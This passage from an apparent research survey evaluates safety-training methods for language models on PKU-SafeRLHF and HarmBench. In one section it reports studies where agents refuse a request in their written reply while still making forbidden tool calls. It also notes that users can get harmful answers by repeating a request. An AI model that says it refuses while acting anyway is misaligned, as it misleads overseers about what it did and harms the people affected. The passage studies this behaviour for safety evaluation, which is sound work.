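The basic safety gain carries over to unfamiliar prompts. Chittepu and colleagues tested their BeaverTails models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF's answer less harmful than the starting model's on 68.1% of prompts and more harmful on 11.5%. Differences between the trained models were less clear. The CVaR version of RAD won against Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, lost on 24.9% and tied on the rest, and each figure varied by about 7 points across seeds.

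The effect of model size is harder to assess. Most of the curves come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues list as weaknesses that their experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and rely mainly on one dataset. PARM steered a 65-billion-parameter model, but that model was from the original Llama generation and had no safety training. None of the published curves covers the strongest models of late 2026.

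Modern assistants have already had extensive safety training, so a test has to detect smaller differences in harmlessness. A few hundred prompts are enough to show Alpaca-7B improving from 45% to 90% harmless. To tell a model that is 99.0% harmless from one that is 99.5% harmless, a researcher would need about 2,300 prompts per model to make the margin of error as small as the gap. At that level, scoring errors would probably matter more than the choice of training method.

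PKU-SafeRLHF also contains no multi-turn conversations, so a model trained and tested on it never faces a user who rephrases a request after a refusal. The usual test, with one answer per prompt, doesn't measure what happens when a user repeats the same request either. A harmless ratio of 97% could mean that every prompt has a 3% chance of getting a harmful answer, in which case a user who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one, if the attempts are independent. It could also mean that 3% of the prompts always get harmful answers and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request makes no difference.

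### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can do harm by calling a tool, such as one that transfers money or opens a patient's record, without writing anything objectionable. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such actions. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools, and used 20 fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls. The last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

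| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

The two models that refused most often in chat had very different records with tools. Command R 7B did best in the last column mainly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. Explicit safety instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 37% under neutral instructions to 11% under explicit safety instructions.

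Only the tool-use requests named a tool, so some of the gap between the two settings may come from this difference in wording. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a starker version of the problem in all six models it tested, where a model would refuse in its written reply while carrying out the forbidden action. There were 219 such cases even when the instructions stressed safety.

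None of these experiments used a model trained with SafeDPO, Safe RLHF or the other methods described here, so they don't show how such a model would behave with tools. They do show that a high score for written refusals is poor evidence about a model's actions. No trade-off curve on PKU-SafeRLHF measures actions, so those would need a separate test.

### The case for a small testbed

Researchers who use PKU-SafeRLHF can fairly reply that they are comparing algorithms, not certifying products. A small model with no safety training suits that purpose because a university group can afford to test changes to a method one at a time. The experiments that separated the effect of SafeDPO's swapped pairs from that of its margin would be far more expensive on a frontier model, and the results would be harder to interpret if earlier safety training had already taught the model to refuse.

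This reply answers the complaint that Alpaca-7B is outdated, but it assumes that the better algorithm on the testbed will also be better elsewhere. Peng and colleagues provide a small check on that assumption. They compared three methods on two starting models, using the first-round cost model on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and GPT-4 on a mixture of 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and other safety datasets. The table gives the share of safe answers:

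| Starting model | Scorer | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 90.6% | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 51.2% | 59.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Cost model | 76.7% | 53.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 45.9% | 25.0% | 68.6% |

RePO came first every time, and the reply depends on that kind of consistency. The order of the other two depended on the test. Under GPT-4, SACPO was 8 points ahead of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and 21 points behind on Llama3.2-3B. Peng and colleagues used the developers' released versions for Alpaca but trained the Llama versions themselves, so differences in tuning may account for some of the reversal.

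Testing more widely need not add much compute, because training usually takes most of it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses PKU-SafeRLHF as one of five sets of safety prompts and also measures accuracy on other tasks. Adding XSTest requires only 450 more answers per model.
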